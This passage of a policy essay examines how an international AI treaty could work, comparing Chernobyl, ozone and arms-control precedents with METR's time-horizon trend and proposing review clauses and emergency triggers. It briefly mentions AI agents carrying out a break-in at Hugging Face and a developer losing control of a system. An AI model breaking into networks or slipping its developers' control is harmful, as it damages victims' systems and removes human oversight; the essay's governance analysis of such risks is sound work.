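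Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a limit set too high could fail without warning. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive checks. Chips also keep spreading, which makes them harder to find. Delay therefore makes the agreement harder to enforce as well as more urgent.

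Their proposal depends on a high estimate of the danger. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that thought the chance was tiny would mainly see the benefits and technological advantage it was giving up. The draft also authorises attacks on AI facilities as a last resort to deter cheating, but a mistaken attack on another country's data centre could start a war. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

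Governments have sometimes banned a technology before it caused a disaster. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is another example. But in both cases governments gave up weapons they could easily do without. The leading AI models, by contrast, are among the most valuable products of the companies that make them, and both major powers consider them important to national security.

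MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore proposes starting with easier steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin to track chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Negotiated limits would come third. The incident channel announced in September 2026 looks like part of the second step, but negotiated limits may not follow, given American resistance to anything like global governance.

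MIRI also accepts that a crisis could prompt action. Its summary lists an alarming near miss as one possible trigger, along with popular support for AI rules and a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. The disagreement with Wilkinson and colleagues is therefore about how much governments could do without a crisis.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

An AI disaster may be harder to trace to its cause than a release of radiation or chemicals. Radiation readings in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident, and air samples helped scientists trace banned CFC-11 to eastern China. An AI failure can look like an ordinary software fault, as in Elmore's imagined hospitals, and a criminal who uses a freely available model may leave no sign of which one. However, AI systems that run on a company's own computers usually leave detailed logs. METR reconstructed much of what hundreds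 of agents had done during the Hugging Face break-in. The evidence may sometimes be better than after a reactor explosion, if the company keeps it and lets others see it.

That company is usually private. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that regulators mostly rely on what AI developers choose to tell them. Chesterman adds that in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members made commitments about their own laws but only called on companies to respect human rights. States can still be powerful when they choose to be, as when American export controls restricted China's access to advanced chips. But the next administration declined to enforce the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting certain model weights.

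The ozone treaties also restricted chemicals made by a few powerful companies, but several of those companies could expect to sell replacements. An AI company has no obvious substitute to sell if governments limit its best product.

AI also has no inspectorate like the IAEA. The closest equivalents are national safety and security institutes, which test models largely by agreement with the companies. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major companies spend in a week. The biological weapons treaty shows that efforts to deepen an agreement can stall without a permanent staff to develop proposals and keep pressing for them. Governments could create an AI inspectorate after a shock, but they would spend the months most favourable to agreement arguing about its powers and budget.

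A government may also respond to an AI incident by trying to develop AI faster. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. An AI system that breaks into well-defended computers shows that such systems are hard to control, but also that they could be useful weapons. The Chernobyl accident gave governments no similar incentive, because it didn't reveal a capability they wanted.

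People may come to accept small incidents as normal, especially once hospitals, banks and offices depend on AI systems. Switching off a system would then cause immediate disruption, so its users would probably prefer a quick repair to a long investigation. But if companies reported small incidents in a common format, frequent incidents would give reviewers something to learn from at each regular review, without waiting for one that frightened everybody.

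### Treaty timetables and the speed of AI

AI also changes much faster than treaties do. In November 2026 METR reported that the "time horizons" of AI models on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The table divides the length of several treaty processes by 3.6 months.

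| Process | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the two 1986 conventions | 5 months | 1.4 |
| One ozone meeting to the next | 1 year | 3.3 |
| One review to the next in the MIRI draft | 3 years | 10 |
| One review to the next in most weapons treaties | 5 years | 17 |
| Iraq's exposure to the Additional Protocol | about 6 years | 20 |

METR found that publicly available models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. Five years of growth at the same rate would multiply that by about 100,000, to roughly 1,400 years of full-time work for one person. It is not clear that a task that long exists or that anyone could test a model on it. This calculation is not a forecast, and the trend may slow down or speed up well before then.

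The measure is also limited. Most of the tasks involve software, and succeeding half the time is a low standard of reliability. METR (2026) explained in a January note that measuring success at 99 percent would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. Longer time horizons also do not translate directly into greater danger, because a model might become much better at programming and only slightly better at helping someone make a weapon.

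Even if time horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow 32-fold between conferences held five years apart, and delegates might be discussing rules for systems that no longer resembled the ones in use. Agreements prompted by a shock could have the same problem. In the invented example near the beginning, a state remained willing to accept inspections for about 1.3 years after a shock. At METR's rate, time horizons would double more than four times in that period, so an agreement reached at the end of it could already be out of date.

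### What a review clause for AI would need

A review clause for AI would need short intervals. The MIRI draft provides for a conference every three years, although Scher and colleagues say the period may need to be shorter. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, requires the parties to meet at least once a year to reconsider its limit on computing. The stated reason is that developers will need less and less computing to build a dangerous system.

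A fixed limit on computing could weaken quickly. In the MIRI paper, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, after three years developers could stay within an unchanged limit and build models that would originally have required 27 times as much computing. The MIRI draft restricts research partly to prevent this, but an agreement without such restrictions would need to lower its limit regularly to stay equally strict.

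Annual meetings have drawbacks. Small countries may not be able to send experts every year, a year may be too short to tell a real trend from noise, and opponents of a limit would get a yearly chance to weaken it. An AI agreement would also need full expert assessments more often than the ozone treaties do. A permanent technical staff could prepare the assessments, so governments would have to consider only the few questions that need a political decision.

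Even an annual meeting can come too late. If an incident is equally likely on any day, the average wait for the next meeting is six months under an annual schedule and two and a half years under a five-yearly one. At METR's rate, about 1.7 and 8.3 doublings would occur during these waits. A review clause could therefore require an early meeting, perhaps within 30 days, after events such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, a developer's loss of control over a system, or a model giving someone serious help with a biological weapon. Countries would have to meet even without proof that anyone had been harmed.

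A capability threshold could also trigger a meeting, for instance if tests showed that a model could break into well-defended networks without human help. Similarly, under the banking rules, a bank's score brings stricter supervision before the bank fails. With a capability threshold, a change in the danger from AI would prompt a review even in a year without an incident.

Companies and governments would have reasons to avoid setting off these triggers. A company might report less if it expected reports to lead to stricter rules, or skip a test if it did not want to know the result. Aviation investigators reduce this problem by examining near misses without assigning blame, but an AI agreement would probably also need outside testers and protection for employees who reported problems. Capability tests are also limited because developers cannot confidently predict what a model will be able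 to do. A test may therefore reveal a dangerous ability only after the model exists, when the meeting could still restrict its release but could no longer prevent its creation.

The government most closely involved in an incident might also try to prevent the meeting, or block its conclusions as Russia did at the 2022 NPT review. The clause should therefore let other parties call the meeting without that government's consent. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can do this if one-third of them agree. In an agreement between two countries, each would need the right to call a meeting alone. Either could then call one for political effect, but holding an unnecessary meeting does less harm than failing to hold a necessary one.

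Finally, the meeting would need the power to tighten limits without a new ratification, as the ozone parties can do through adjustments. The MIRI draft partly provides this power. The head of its technical body can change a computing limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Scher and colleagues defend the need for consensus because it makes the limits hard to weaken, but it also makes them hard to strengthen, since either government could let an emergency limit lapse by withholding approval.

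Drafters could instead have an emergency limit stay in place until both governments agreed to lift it, much as the second Montreal cut was to go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. This would overcome delay and deny either government an easy veto. But it would give an international official great power over two rival states and some of their most valuable companies. Scher and colleagues worry about overzealous officials imposing restrictions that do little good. Many legislatures would also object to binding their countries to future limits they had not seen. As a compromise, the treaty could set a range within which officials must act, so that each legislature could approve the strictest possible limit in advance.

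Voting would help less in an AI treaty than it does in the ozone treaties. If the treaty depends on the United States and China, neither can outvote the other, and a majority of smaller countries could not make either of them comply or keep them from leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty limiting AI. START let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, an unexpected tightening of the limits might convince a government that it had grounds to withdraw.

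START also had a fixed term of fifteen years, which the parties could agree to extend by five years at a time. A much shorter term for an AI agreement would force both governments to decide whether to renew it, as the NPT's parties had to in 1995. This deadline would give each side a chance to demand stricter terms, but it would also let a reluctant government end the agreement by doing nothing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired without a successor.

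All of this assumes an agreement whose limits can be reviewed, and the United States and China do not have one. For now, they could attach a review clause only to something like their incident channel. Officials could meet every six months, and within weeks of any serious incident, to go through the alerts each side had sent and the events it had failed to report. They could then revise the list of incidents that each side must report. This would be a very small step, but both governments could take it without limiting what their companies build.
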